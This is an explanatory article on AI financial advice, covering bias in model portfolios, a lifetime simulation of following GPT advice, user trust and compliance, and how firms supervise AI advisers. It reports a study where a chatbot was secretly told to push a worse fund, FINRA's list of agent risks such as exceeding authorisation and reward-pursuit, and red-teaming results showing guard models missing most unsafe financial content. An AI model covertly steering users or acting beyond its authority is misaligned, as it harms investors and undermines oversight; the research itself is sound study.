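The warning reduced the models' response to genuine changes as much as to mistakes, because it gave them no way to tell the two apart. Asking the client a question did let them tell the difference, but it adds a step for the client and requires keeping her earlier answers on file. With the question, one model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, also recommended about 3 points less in stocks to clients who had changed nothing. The conditions were ideal, since the models were given the question and the clients replied clearly. A real adviser has to notice that something needs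 asking, and a real client may not know why her answer changed.

This kind of question would suit Ruth well. She may have no earlier risk answer on file, but "aggressive" and "three years" conflict just as two different answers would.

### Biases shared by every client's portfolio

A model can respond well to a client's circumstances and still tilt every portfolio in the same direction. The best-known evidence, now mostly of historical interest, comes from *Biased echoes* (2025), in which Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann asked ChatGPT 3.5, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini how to invest $10,000, varying the client's age and appetite for risk. They compared the 270 answers with a cheap global stock fund.

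The models put over 93% of the stock holdings in US companies, against 59% in the fund. More than half the money went into individual stocks or actively managed funds, which usually cost more than funds that track an index. The models also favoured the stocks that investors had traded most in the previous three months. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed similar tilts in a smaller check. Asking ChatGPT for a portfolio without management fees barely lowered the costs. Telling it to avoid common mistakes such as poor diversification worked better, but the US share was still about 80%.

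A world fund is a debatable benchmark for someone asking in English about investing dollars, since human advisers also favour their home market. The extra risk also did not clearly hurt returns. Over the following 18 months, ChatGPT's and Gemini's portfolios did about as well as the fund after adjusting for volatility, helped by a boom in technology stocks, while Copilot's did worse. Language models may also now recommend less stock-picking, since the simulated clients in *AI Financial Advice* (2026) were advised to hold only 2% to 3% of their wealth in individual stocks, cryptocurrency and similar assets.

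Ruth did not mention her deadline in her question, so what a model assumes when a client leaves something out could matter more to her. Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, had three models fill in the broker Charles Schwab's investor questionnaire 100 times each, answering as an individual investor. GPT-4o's answers fit a moderately aggressive profile, while those of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 fit a moderate one. All three answered as long-term investors. Only one of the 300 completed questionnaires gave an investment period of less than three years, and six gave three to five years.

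The researchers then told the models what sort of investor to be. Risk scores changed as expected, but the effect on time horizon differed between models. GPT-4o chose a longer horizon when it played a risk-seeking investor than when it played a cautious one. Gemini chose a shorter one, and Llama's hardly changed. A model that behaved like GPT-4o might take Ruth's "aggressive" to mean that she had plenty of time. These are older models playing investors rather than advising them, so this is only a plausible way for the advice to go wrong.

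Details unrelated to the client can also affect a model's advice. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) showed models irrelevant images before they chose between a safe asset and a risky one. Cheerful images raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points but barely changed the models' estimates of the chance that the risky asset was good. A model can therefore describe a risk correctly and still recommend the wrong thing, which is a reason to test its recommendations as well as its knowledge.

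### Whether people or robo-advisers do better

Ross and Lo did not test human advisers. The closest comparison is a Canadian study that Feng and colleagues cite, *Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2014), which analysed the portfolios of about 800,000 clients of more than 10,000 advisers. The clients' risk tolerance, age, income, time horizon and other recorded traits explained only 13% of the variation in how much they held in stocks. Adding the adviser's identity raised this to 32%. When clients switched advisers, the new adviser's habits still helped to explain what they held, so cautious people choosing cautious advisers does not fully explain the pattern.

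The comparable figure for GPT-4o's stock allocations was 88%. This gap exaggerates the difference, because real portfolios are messier than recommendations to invented clients. Even so, the two faults look quite different. GPT-4o's advice followed the client's profile closely but mostly used one line of it, while the Canadian advisers' clients held portfolios that often had little to do with their profiles. Feature concentration would not capture this second fault because, as Ross and Lo warn, it is unreliable when the surrogate predicts poorly.

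The average Canadian adviser might not have protected Ruth either. Advisers' most risk-tolerant clients held about 80% of their portfolios in stocks, and the share in stocks fell by only 5 to 10 percentage points as retirement approached.

More direct comparisons use the same clients for both sides. *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?* (Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues, 2024) reports a web experiment in which professional advisers responded to investors' characteristics broadly as portfolio theory recommends, and more strongly than lay people did, but were also influenced by their own portfolios. In a 2026 follow-up cited by Bakshi and colleagues, the same group found that a language model's advice was about three times as sensitive to declared risk tolerance as human advice.

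*Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025) compared 190 private-banking advisers with ChatGPT and Gemini. Each adviser and model chose one of seven portfolios for each of ten fictional wealthy clients. On average, the models chose safer portfolios than the advisers did and varied them less between clients. The final version of the study covered nine models. According to King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026), most set-ups were still less responsive than the advisers to differences between clients, but some newer models recommended more risk than the advisers did, and one set-up of GPT-5.2 closely matched the overall spread of human recommendations. Even with a matching spread, a model could assign the portfolios to different clients than a human would.

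Heuristic collapse could explain why one study found a model too responsive while the other found most models not responsive enough. A model that reacts strongly to one stated preference may react little to the rest of a client's circumstances. This remains a guess, because the studies used different models and clients.

Excessive caution also lowers expected returns. In the King's study, £100,000 invested on the advice of the most cautious set-up would grow to an estimated £189,100 over 20 years, compared with £230,700 under the average human recommendation. A typical adviser's fee of 1% a year would reduce the human figure to £190,300, removing almost all of the advantage.

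Robo-advisers can do better than either on this measure, because a firm can write a rule that gives time horizon a fixed weight and an auditor can confirm that it does. Their record on diversification is also good. Loos, Ma and colleagues (2024) studied customers of a large German bank who began using its robo-adviser and found that they diversified more, favoured German investments less and paid lower fees, although they took considerably more risk. But a good rule does not help a client who never changes the default settings. Gamba and colleagues describe research on a platform whose default was 50% in stocks. Investors who had previously held only stocks stayed at the default, and first-time users were the least likely to change it.

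## How people use the advice and what following it would do

Advice that depends too heavily on one fact about a client can still be better than what she would do alone. Many people own no stocks and have almost no emergency savings, and even a standard portfolio and a savings target would help them. How much an AI adviser helps or harms its users also depends on what they ask, how closely they follow its answers and whether they notice bad ones.

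### A simulated lifetime of advice

*AI Financial Advice*, by the economists Choukhmane, de Silva, Lin and Akuzawa, estimates what would happen to people who asked a language model about their money every year and followed its advice. The economists surveyed 1,000 US adults, of whom 952 passed their checks. Each respondent wrote three prompts: one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend over the coming year and one asking how to invest. The sample roughly matched the US population by age, gender and income, though it included too many unemployed people and too few people over 70 or on the lowest incomes.

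The economists combined these prompts with a life-cycle model, which treats a person's spending, saving and investing as a single plan for her whole life. A simulated person starts work at 22 with no savings, retires at 65 and dies by 90. Her pay follows a typical career path with random gains and setbacks, and she may lose her job. In retirement she receives Social Security benefits based on her lifetime earnings. Each year she decides how much to spend and how to divide her savings between investments. If she can choose only bonds and a stock fund, and we ignore taxes on returns, her wealth changes as follows:

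$$W_{t+1}=(W_t+Y_t-C_t)\,\bigl[1+r+\alpha_t(R_{t+1}-r)\bigr]$$

*W* is her wealth, *Y* her income after tax, *C* her spending and *α* the share of her savings in stocks. Bonds return *r* and stocks return *R*, which she doesn't know in advance. In the theoretical benchmark, she chooses *C* and *α* each year to make her expected lifetime satisfaction as large as possible. In simplified form, this is

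$$E\sum_{t}\beta^{t}\,S_t\,\frac{C_t^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}$$

where *S*ₜ is the probability that she is still alive, *β* is the weight she gives next year's satisfaction relative to this year's, and *γ* measures her dislike of risk. Each extra dollar of spending adds less satisfaction than the one before, so the best plan keeps spending fairly steady. She saves while she earns well and draws on her savings when she loses her job or retires.

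To simulate AI advice, the economists replaced this calculation with a language model's answers. For each year of a simulated person's life, they drew a prompt written by a respondent of similar age, income and employment status and replaced its figures with the simulated person's. GPT-5.2 answered in up to 200 words, and a smaller model converted the answer into dollar amounts. The simulation then drew that year's pay and investment returns at random and moved to the next year.

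One simulated person is 26, takes home $62,223 a year and has $24,380 saved. Her prompt came from a 25-year-old who wanted to go out more without sacrificing savings. GPT-5.2 recommended an emergency fund, automatic investing and a separate account for fun. In dollars, this meant spending $44,378 and saving $17,845, including $12,445 in stock funds. After a year of modest returns, she had $43,310.

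### Where the advice improves on what people do

| | What respondents do now | If people followed the advice every year |
|---|---|---|
| Own any stocks | About two-thirds | Nearly everyone |
| Average share of savings in stocks | About 30% | About 65% |
| Have less than $10,000 in financial wealth | More than 20% in every age group | Almost nobody after age 30 |

People who followed the advice would typically have over $1 million by retirement, in 2025 dollars. They would also start reducing their share in stocks at around 45, in line with the theory. Respondents' actual share in stocks changed little with age and, if anything, rose until 55. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar advice.

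Most of this improvement comes from following the advice for decades. When the economists applied a single round of advice to respondents' current finances, stock ownership rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points and the average share in stocks by about 5. The comparison also favours the AI because it is between simulated people who follow the advice perfectly and real people, and anyone who stuck to a sensible savings plan for 40 years would compare well with the average household.

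The advice was weaker when circumstances changed. After a job loss, income in the simulation fell by about half, and GPT-5.2's recommended spending fell by about as much, even for people with plenty of savings. Someone with that much saved who followed the theory would barely cut her spending, because she would draw on her savings instead. GPT-5.2 also tended to recommend where to put new savings without recommending changes to existing holdings, so after a long rise in the stock market, a client who followed its advice would be taking more risk than she had originally chosen.

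GPT-5.2 probably also recommended too much saving. The economists found that the theory best matched its recommendations with an ordinary risk aversion (*γ*) of 5.3 but a *β* of 1.034, which describes someone who cares more about next year's satisfaction than this year's. In retirement, more than 98% of its recommended withdrawals were 4% of savings or less, in line with a popular rule of thumb, whereas people following the theory would spend their savings faster.

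The economists measured wealth and portfolios rather than welfare. The difference matters because a woman who spends too little at 30 and again at 80 may die rich without having been better off. The economists suggest that the high savings target could be justified because people tend to save less than they are told to.

### How much depends on the question

Respondents' descriptions of their finances averaged 43 words, and only about a third mentioned a dollar amount. MIT Sloan's summary of the research gives a typical prompt: "Where should I invest starting with $50 and consistently adding $25 a month after?" The writer leaves out her age, her debts and what the money is for. A model can only ask about these details or make assumptions. Ruth's question similarly leaves out her three-year deadline. The simulation did not let GPT-5.2 ask follow-up questions, so a real conversation could go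 better.

The economists also wrote their own structured prompt, which set out the person's finances, gave assumptions about returns and taxes, and told the model to act as a professional adviser trained in life-cycle planning. With this prompt, GPT-5.2 recommended smaller spending cuts after a job loss and relied less on round numbers, and the estimate of *β* fell to a more reasonable 0.99. It still failed to rebalance portfolios.

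Asking for a life-cycle plan seems to have contributed more to this improvement than supplying missing figures. When the economists added the simulated person's full figures to the respondents' own prompts, the advice hardly changed. Few clients would know to ask for such a plan, but the operator of an AI adviser can include the request in the adviser's instructions. The added figures covered only facts in the life-cycle model, such as income and savings, so this test provides little evidence about the effect of omitting a deadline like Ruth's.

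The economists then repeated the simulation using only prompts from particular groups. Everyone in the simulation had the same luck with pay and markets, so the differences in wealth came from the prompts and GPT-5.2's answers.

| Whose prompts | Average wealth at 60, against the comparison group | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| People who got any of five financial literacy questions wrong, against those who got all five right | $46,000 (4.1%) lower | Less in stocks |
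| People who had not used AI for financial advice, against those who had | $100,000 (5.7%) lower | Less saving |
| Women, against men | $60,000 (4.1%) lower | Less in stocks |

To find out why women received more cautious advice, the economists randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to prompts that did not reveal the writer's gender. GPT-5.2 recommended a share in diversified stock funds that was 1.5 percentage points lower for prompts written by women and labelled female than for prompts written by men and labelled male. About 1 point of this gap came from what women wrote. The remaining half point came from the label alone, so GPT-5.2 advised men and women differently on the same question. Labels stating the person's race had almost no effect.

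### Stated trust and reported use

The simulation assumes that people ask for advice and follow it. Surveys give some idea of how many people are willing to do so. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports a survey of 666 people in the UK on 24 July 2026. All were aged 18 to 40 and either owned investments or would consider buying some within a year. Of these, 56% said they trusted AI tools, compared with 47% for TV and radio, 46% for the press and 29% for social media influencers.

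Many of them misunderstood their legal position. The FCA does not regulate general-purpose chatbots, but 44% believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated, and 32% mistakenly expected compensation if AI advice went wrong. They were better informed about the technology, as 73% knew that AI can give inaccurate information and 86% understood that they should check its sources.

Even so, 38% thought it was fine to make an investment decision based solely on what an AI tool told them. This figure and the one for checking sources add up to 124%, so at least 24% of respondents thought both that people should check sources and that relying solely on AI was acceptable. The 38% figure measures opinion, and some of these people may never have made such a decision.

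Trust is much lower outside this group. A separate FCA review found that about 26% of the UK population trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, according to JURIST's *UK financial regulator publishes landmark AI review*.

Estimates of how many people use AI for financial advice vary widely. In the survey for *AI Financial Advice*, 48% of respondents had used AI for financial advice or information in the previous three months. MIT IDE's *AI financial advisors and the surprising ways we put trust in AI* cites a 2026 survey for the bank TD in which more than half of respondents used AI to help manage their finances, up from 10% a year earlier. But a nationally representative US survey cited in *Trustworthy FinAInce* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) found that 18% of those who had sought financial guidance in the past year had used AI tools, while 32% had consulted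 a professional. "Managing finances" can include asking simple questions, such as what an index fund is, and people who take online surveys may use AI more than others do. All these figures are self-reported.

### How far people follow the advice

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical pension between 11 products. The employees then saw one of two AI-generated portfolios and could revise their choices. The aggressive portfolio, from GPT-4 Turbo, had 60% in high-risk or very high-risk products. The conservative one, which GPT-4o produced from the same information, had 20%. Participants could earn a bonus that depended on simulated returns, which gave them a reason to choose carefully.

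After seeing the advice, 81% of participants changed their portfolios, and nearly all of these moved towards the recommendation, on average about halfway. Choi and colleagues found that the difference between the two groups' final portfolios was about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations. A short explanation of the recommended portfolio made no detectable difference.

The advice changed how much risk people took without detectably improving the return they could expect for that risk. Partial compliance limits the damage from bad advice but also the benefit of good advice. Some people did not fully follow the advice because they overrated their original portfolios. While 27% believed that theirs offered both a higher return and lower risk than the recommendation, this was true for only 3%. The experiment took place in spring 2024, and people may follow current models more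 closely.

*My Advisor, Her AI, and Me* describes a field experiment in which customers of a large European savings bank received investment advice either from an AI alone or from an AI and a human banker together. The results suggest that involving the banker can make people more willing to follow the advice.

### Whether users notice bad advice

To test whether people can recognise bad advice, researchers need a financial choice with a right answer. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, constructed one from fund fees. Participants first decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same fictional index. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, and fund B charged 6 units and 3%. For someone investing *x* units each period, the shares of the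 index's growth that she keeps are proportional to

$$A:\ (x-2)\times 0.91\qquad\qquad B:\ (x-6)\times 0.97$$

At *x* = 100 these come to 89.2 and 91.2, so fund B pays more whatever the index does. Fund A is better for anyone investing 66 units or less. A participant's attitude to risk doesn't affect which fund is right for her.

Greubel and colleagues found that 64% of participants chose the better fund without advice. Other participants could talk to a chatbot built on GPT-5 mini before choosing, but it was secretly instructed to promote one of the funds, picked at random. The model could give good advice, since it identified the better fund 99% of the time when asked neutrally.

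| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90% | 35% |
| Human without professional experience | 80% | 49% |

Most participants followed the chatbot whichever way it steered them. In the bank version, they knew that another participant, playing the bank, received a bonus that depended on their choice, but the chatbot was no less persuasive. In a smaller test with people who worked as financial advisers, the gap between humans and AI was smaller but still there. Participants earned only £4.46 on average, so they had less reason to check the arithmetic than they would with their own savings. The chatbot also steered people deliberately, which is a different problem from giving bad advice by mistake.

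The evidence on unintentional mistakes is older and thinner. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues recruited 64 people at a university to play investors with set preferences. An AI adviser, built on a small 2024 model, interviewed them about those preferences and then discussed four stocks with them. The researchers compared each participant's ranking of the stocks with an expert's, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones.

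When the interview had captured most of the investor's preferences, the correlation averaged 0.48. When it had not, the correlation was −0.23, worse than the 0.11 with an adviser that had no information about them. Participants could not tell the personalised adviser from the non-personalised one, and rated both 5.69 out of 7 for competence. In another comparison, they were more willing to use an adviser with an extroverted manner than one with a conscientious manner, although their rankings were further from the expert's after talking to the extroverted adviser. Current models would interview clients much better, but there is no obvious reason to think clients have become better at judging the advice.

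People judge advice by how it is written. Kapadia and colleagues showed 285 US adults recommendations on topics such as credit card debt and emergency savings. They kept the substance of each recommendation the same but wrote it in the style of an AI assistant, a financial planner or an online forum. Participants found the planner's style clearer, better reasoned and more relevant than the AI style, and they worried less about being misled, even after the researchers accounted for the label saying who had written it. A language model can imitate a financial planner's style on request, so a professional tone is poor evidence that the advice is good.

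The same persuasiveness can help people who hold false beliefs about money. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026), each participant talked with a chatbot about a financial misconception they held. Chatbots instructed to correct the misconception reduced belief in it by about 49 points more, on a scale from −100 to 100, than an unrelated task did. In a related study, the correction was still present ten days later.

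A chatbot told only to discuss the misconception had no effect on average, but 27.6% of participants became at least 5 points more convinced of it, compared with 10.8% after the unrelated task. One reason may be that the model did not consistently reject misconceptions. When Ross and colleagues repeatedly asked GPT-4o about common ones, its answers sometimes endorsed them. An operator that wants its AI adviser to challenge clients' mistakes may therefore have to instruct it to do so.

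### Why losses are hard to measure

None of these surveys and experiments measured what people lost by acting on AI advice with their own savings. Such losses are hard to observe because clients often cannot tell good advice from bad, even afterwards. Live Science's *AI is giving people bad money advice*, by a finance professor, compares financial advice to a mechanic's diagnosis in this respect. A tax mistake may surface only in an audit, and a bad plan for drawing down a pension may do no visible harm until stocks fall. If Ruth put her $40,000 into stocks and the market rose for three years, she would have no reason to think the advice had been unsuitable.

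The closest evidence on real investors comes from Moss, Wegner and Zechman's *AI meets DIY* (2026), which *AI Financial Advice* cites. Using data from an AI-powered investment adviser, they found that investors acted on its recommendations, and that those who intervened more earned worse returns for the risk they took. This might mean that people should leave such a system alone, or that those who intervene most are worse investors to begin with.

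## Which human checks disappear and what replaces them

If clients often cannot recognise bad advice, somebody else has to catch it before they act. At a conventional advisory firm, several people share this job. With an AI adviser, a client can go from asking a question to placing an order without involving most of them. The firm then relies on the client's approval, later reviews or more software.

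### Five checks in a conventional firm

Suppose Ruth takes her $40,000 to an ordinary firm. The adviser holds a licence, which he could lose. He interviews her and will probably ask when she needs the money. If he recommends a stock fund anyway, a supervisor who has never met her may read the recommendation and notice the three-year deadline in her file. Either of them can pass a difficult case to a compliance officer or a tax specialist. Later, the adviser calls Ruth to ask whether anything has changed.

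FINRA's Rule 3110, cited in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), requires US brokers to have a supervisory system reasonably designed for their business. Supervision covers messages as well as trades, and *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang et al., 2025) notes that a firm may need a supervisor's approval before it writes to a large group of clients. A supervisor can approve a brochure once before the firm sends it to 10,000 people, but an AI adviser writes 10,000 different answers that nobody reads in advance.

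The table shows what can happen to each check, first with a general chatbot and then with an AI adviser run by a careful, regulated firm.

| Check | General chatbot | AI adviser at a careful regulated firm |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed adviser | Passed to the client, who has to judge the chatbot's competence | Automated, though the firm tests the model and names staff who answer for it |
| Fact-finding interview | Passed to the client, who decides what to mention | Automated, through questions and account data |
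| Supervisor's review of recommendations and messages | Automated, by whatever filters the AI company runs | Sampled, while software screens the rest |
| Escalation | Passed to the client, who has to decide to see a professional | Kept, for cases that the software flags |
| Periodic review | Passed to the client, who has to ask again | Automated |

Few firms have adopted clear policies on human oversight of AI, according to *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* (Shaw, 2026).

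A licence is hard to replace because a human adviser stays much the same after passing an exam, but a model may not. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which sets standards for financial regulators worldwide, warned in a June 2026 draft that suppliers may change the model behind a product without giving the firm adequate notice. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the final report as adding that an agent's capabilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. A firm therefore has to repeat its tests after each change, and it needs a way to detect changes that its supplier hasn't mentioned.

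Software can take over the interview with less loss if it asks the right questions. In the experiment by Bakshi and colleagues, one clarifying question removed almost all the effect of a mistaken answer. Periodic review might improve, because a program can check every week whether a client's salary has stopped. Escalation is harder to replace, because a human adviser can refer a case when something about it bothers him, while software refers only the cases that a rule or classifier flags.

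### FINRA's position on supervision

FINRA intends its rules to be technologically neutral, so a broker that hands work to a language model still has the same duty to supervise that work. IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI* quotes FINRA's chief information officer, Steve Randich, as saying that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI". He also wants firms to have accountable people who look at the results, and expects this to matter more as AI agents spread.

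FINRA's annual report of 9 December 2025 was its first to discuss the risks of AI agents, according to Debevoise & Plimpton's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The report, still FINRA's latest in early December 2026, covers seven risks. An agent may act without anyone's approval, or go beyond what the user intended or authorised. Its reasoning may take so many steps that nobody can trace the result. It may disclose sensitive data, lack the specialist knowledge a task needs, or pursue a badly designed reward in ways that harm investors. It also has the general faults of generative AI, such as bias and invented facts.

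Human brokers also exceed their authority and leak data. A less familiar problem, according to Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a FINRA post from January 2026, is that agents lack the tacit knowledge that employees have and may also lack the transparency and predictability that ordinary supervision relies on. A supervisor who has worked with an adviser for ten years knows roughly which of his recommendations to read closely, but has no such sense of a model deployed last month.

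FINRA's staff found brokers beginning to explore six types of AI agent, including some that devise and execute trading strategies. But brokers still used generative AI most commonly to summarise documents, so most of the industry had not delegated advice to a model.

Most of FINRA's suggestions are measures for firms to consider, such as storing prompts and outputs, recording which version of the model they used and when, limiting what an agent can do, and having people regularly check outputs for errors. FINRA does not say how many outputs a person should read. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, infers that FINRA expects brokers to maintain at least some human oversight or adapted quality control after setting up an AI system. Sheppard Mullin's *FINRA Highlights Supervisory Risks And Use Cases For Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that firms remain responsible for supervising even highly autonomous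 tools.

This neutrality is attractive because a broker cannot escape a duty by buying software. But the "reasonably designed" standard is easier to interpret when a supervisor can read a good share of what his firm recommends. Corso (2026) reports in *FINRA Pressed To Tighten 'Finfluencer,' AI Communications* that a coalition of state regulators urged FINRA to monitor brokers' use of AI in public communications more closely, while FINRA was considering giving firms more leeway.

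The SEC's examination priorities for fiscal year 2027, released in October 2026, include checking whether algorithms produce advice consistent with investors' profiles, according to National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities*. To do this properly, examiners will need to compare the advice given to many clients, because heuristic collapse doesn't show in a single conversation.

Firms could also control agents in some of the ways they control staff. *Does Your AI Need a Boss?*, by the lawyers Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, recommends separating what an agent can access from what it has authority to do, and backing written instructions with technical limits. If Ruth authorises an agent to invest $2,000, for example, the software should reject an order for $2,001 whatever the model writes. The paper also recommends testing powerful agents under adversarial conditions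 and restricting, retraining or suspending those that exceed their authority.

The FSB went further in its draft, telling firms to treat AI as "synthetic employees", but dropped the phrase from its final guidance in October. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the FSB now tells firms that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. The two views are compatible in practice. A spending limit works on both an employee and an agent, but an agent may not question an odd instruction as a sensible employee would.

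### The arithmetic of scale

A human adviser makes few enough recommendations for someone to check them all. The Canadian study covered about 800,000 clients and 10,000 advisers, an average of about 80 clients per adviser. If each client received four recommendations a year, a supervisor spending two minutes on each would need about 11 hours a year to check one adviser's work.

Now take 30 million agent transactions a day. This is an illustration, although the number is close to Robinhood's count of daily tool uses, many of which only look something up. If reviewers read 1% of the transactions and spend two minutes on each, the work takes

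$$30{,}000{,}000\times 0.01\times 2\ \text{minutes}=600{,}000\ \text{minutes}=10{,}000\ \text{hours a day}$$

This would occupy 1,250 people working eight-hour days, and they would still leave 99% of the transactions unread.

How much a firm can review depends heavily on what counts as a transaction. Suppose a broker has 200,000 agent accounts and each places one order a day. Reviewing 1% of the orders takes 67 hours of work a day, or eight or nine people. Reviewing all of them takes more than 800 people. A firm can therefore give orders much more human attention if it ignores price look-ups, and can examine large or unusual orders more closely still if it reviews only those.

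Random sampling is better at finding common faults than at protecting individuals. If a fault affects one transaction in 10,000, then 3,000 of the 30 million are faulty each day. A 1% sample contains about 30 of these, enough to alert the firm if the reviewers recognise them, but the other 2,970 go through unseen. To find out that the fault exists, the firm needs far fewer reviews. The chance of seeing at least one case in *n* reviews is

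$$1-(1-p)^n$$

where *p* is the share of transactions with the fault. With *p* at 1 in 10,000, 30,000 reviews give a 95% chance, and they take 1,000 hours in total.

Two minutes is also optimistic for reviewing an agent's work. The FSB notes that an agent can take hundreds of steps and go wrong at any of them. If a task has 200 steps and each has a 0.1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 18%. A reviewer with two minutes would have 0.6 seconds for each step. In its draft, the FSB accepted that people cannot monitor agents' decisions in real time as the use of agents grows, and said that effective monitoring may need another AI. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes the FSB's oversight recommendations as shaped by these limits.

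### Asking the client to approve

The client is the cheapest substitute for a supervisor, and can approve each order with a tap. This protects her from some mistakes. If she asked for a bond fund and the agent is about to buy an oil company's shares, she will probably notice. She also knows things about her life that aren't in any file.

But approving an order does not make it suitable. Suppose the screen shows "Buy $36,000 of a stock fund?" Ruth wrongly thinks of herself as an aggressive investor, so the order looks right to her, and asking her to confirm it only repeats her misjudgment. A supervisor would have caught the mistake because he did not share her view of herself.

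Repetition weakens the check further. An agent that requests approval ten times a day makes about 2,500 requests in a year of trading. If one in 500 is bad, Ruth will see five bad orders among almost 2,500 good ones. After a few weeks of sensible requests she may approve them by habit, without reading. The share of bad orders she stops is

$$s=q\times r$$

where *q* is the share of requests she reads properly and *r* is the chance that she recognises a bad order when she reads it. If she reads one in five and recognises a third of the bad ones, she stops about 7%, or one bad order every three years.

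These numbers are invented, but a third may be reasonable for *r*. In the fund-fee experiment by Greubel and colleagues, only about a third of participants chose the better fund when the chatbot promoted the worse one. That chatbot was meant to mislead them, so people may do better against unintentional errors. But participants had plenty of time to make a single choice, unlike someone approving her tenth trade of the day. An explanation on the approval screen may not help much, since explanations made no detectable difference to the South Korean pension savers whom Choi and colleagues tested.

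Asking for human approval less often should help. CNA reports that under the FSB's final guidance, firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, with more intensive oversight in higher-risk cases. A firm could let small, routine purchases through and hold for approval any order that moves more than a tenth of the client's savings or conflicts with a fact on file. The limit has to apply to running totals, since 20 orders of $100 move as much money as one of $2,000.

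Ruth's order would trigger both rules. The screen could then remind her of the three-year deadline, show how much she would lose in a market crash like 2008's, and let her change the date if it is wrong. The warning works only if the software looks up the deadline separately from the search that missed her note the first time.

Some triggers should send the order to staff. The client can say whether her plans have changed, but a professional can better judge whether a complicated product suits those plans. At eight or nine full-time reviewers for every 2,000 orders a day, a firm could afford to have someone review a few unusual orders properly.

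### Reviewing after the event

A firm can also let orders through and review them later. Clients don't have to wait, and reviewers can concentrate on the cases that went badly. They can also look for patterns across clients that they couldn't see by approving orders one at a time. If every client who writes "aggressive" gets 90% in stocks, reviewers will see it when they compare portfolios with time horizons each week.

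If a firm checks advice only by reviewing its logs, it may find mistakes after the money has moved. A broker can reverse a bad purchase by selling, but the price may have fallen, and the sale may create a tax bill. The FSB warns that people may find an agent's unauthorised actions difficult or impossible to undo. A fault can also affect more clients the longer the firm waits to check. If it affects 50 clients each working day and the firm reviews its logs every Friday, up to 250 may have acted on bad advice before the review.

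Planning the review does not guarantee that it happens. When FINRA examined how brokers watch for market manipulation, it found firms that reviewed alerts late, did not record their findings, or gave the work too few people and too little training. Those alerts came from conventional surveillance systems, and an AI adviser may produce far more.

A reviewer of an AI adviser's work also needs to see everything the model read, because an answer based on the wrong facts can still look sensible. In Ruth's case, the final message might show a reasonable portfolio for an aggressive investor. Only the retrieved records would show that the note about the three years was missing. If the firm has stored only the question and the answer, the reviewer will probably approve the portfolio.

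### What guard models miss

A guard model is a separate classifier that screens a model's inputs or outputs. It can check every message, which no human team could do, and pass the suspicious ones to a person. Gehrmann and colleagues, most of them at the financial data company Bloomberg, tested whether guard models can detect the problems that matter in finance.

The researchers began with 14 kinds of risky content, based on the rules for investment managers, brokers and the companies that supply them with technology. Two of the 14 are open categories for risks specific to a country or a product. The researchers left those two out and merged non-financial advice, such as medical or legal advice, with irrelevance, which left 11 categories to test.

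The examples came from four red-teaming events, in which people with backgrounds in security, AI engineering and finance tried to make financial question-answering systems misbehave. At least three trained annotators labelled each message, and the majority decided the final label. This produced 10,400 inputs (5,898 unsafe) and 7,340 outputs (772 unsafe). Separately, experts wrote 649 ordinary business questions that a guard model should let through.

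The researchers then ran four openly available guard models: Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3, AEGIS and ShieldGemma. Each ran once with its default instructions and once with expanded instructions describing the financial categories. Recall is the share of unsafe messages that a guard model flags.

| Guard model | Recall on inputs, default | Recall on inputs, expanded | Recall on outputs, default | Recall on outputs, expanded | Ordinary questions flagged, default | Ordinary questions flagged, expanded |
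|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 7% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22% | 23% | 12% | 13% | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| AEGIS | 17% | 22% | 11% | 12% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 35% | 2% | 25% | 0.0% | 32.8% |

With default settings, even the best of the four models missed 78% of unsafe inputs and 88% of unsafe outputs (about 680 of 772), and clients act on the outputs. Expanded instructions barely helped three of the models. The same instructions more than tripled ShieldGemma's recall on inputs, but it then flagged 213 of the 649 ordinary questions, so a firm that used it this way would block about a third of its clients' legitimate questions.

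The results differ a good deal between categories. The table gives the highest recall any of the four models achieved in each category.

| Category | What it covers | Best recall, default | Best recall, expanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential disclosure | Sensitive non-public information | 14% | 24% |
| Counterfactual narrative | Information built on a false premise | 16% | 26% |
| Defamation | False claims that harm a reputation | 12% | 20% |
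| Discrimination (10 examples) | Open or indirect discrimination | 50% | 60% |
| Financial services impartiality | Recommendations to trade, price forecasts, choice of broker | 32% | 73% |
| Financial services misconduct | Inside information, market manipulation, bribery | 43% | 56% |
| Irrelevance | Topics outside the firm's business | 13% | 16% |
| Offensive language (46 examples) | Vulgar or insulting wording | 43% | 52% |
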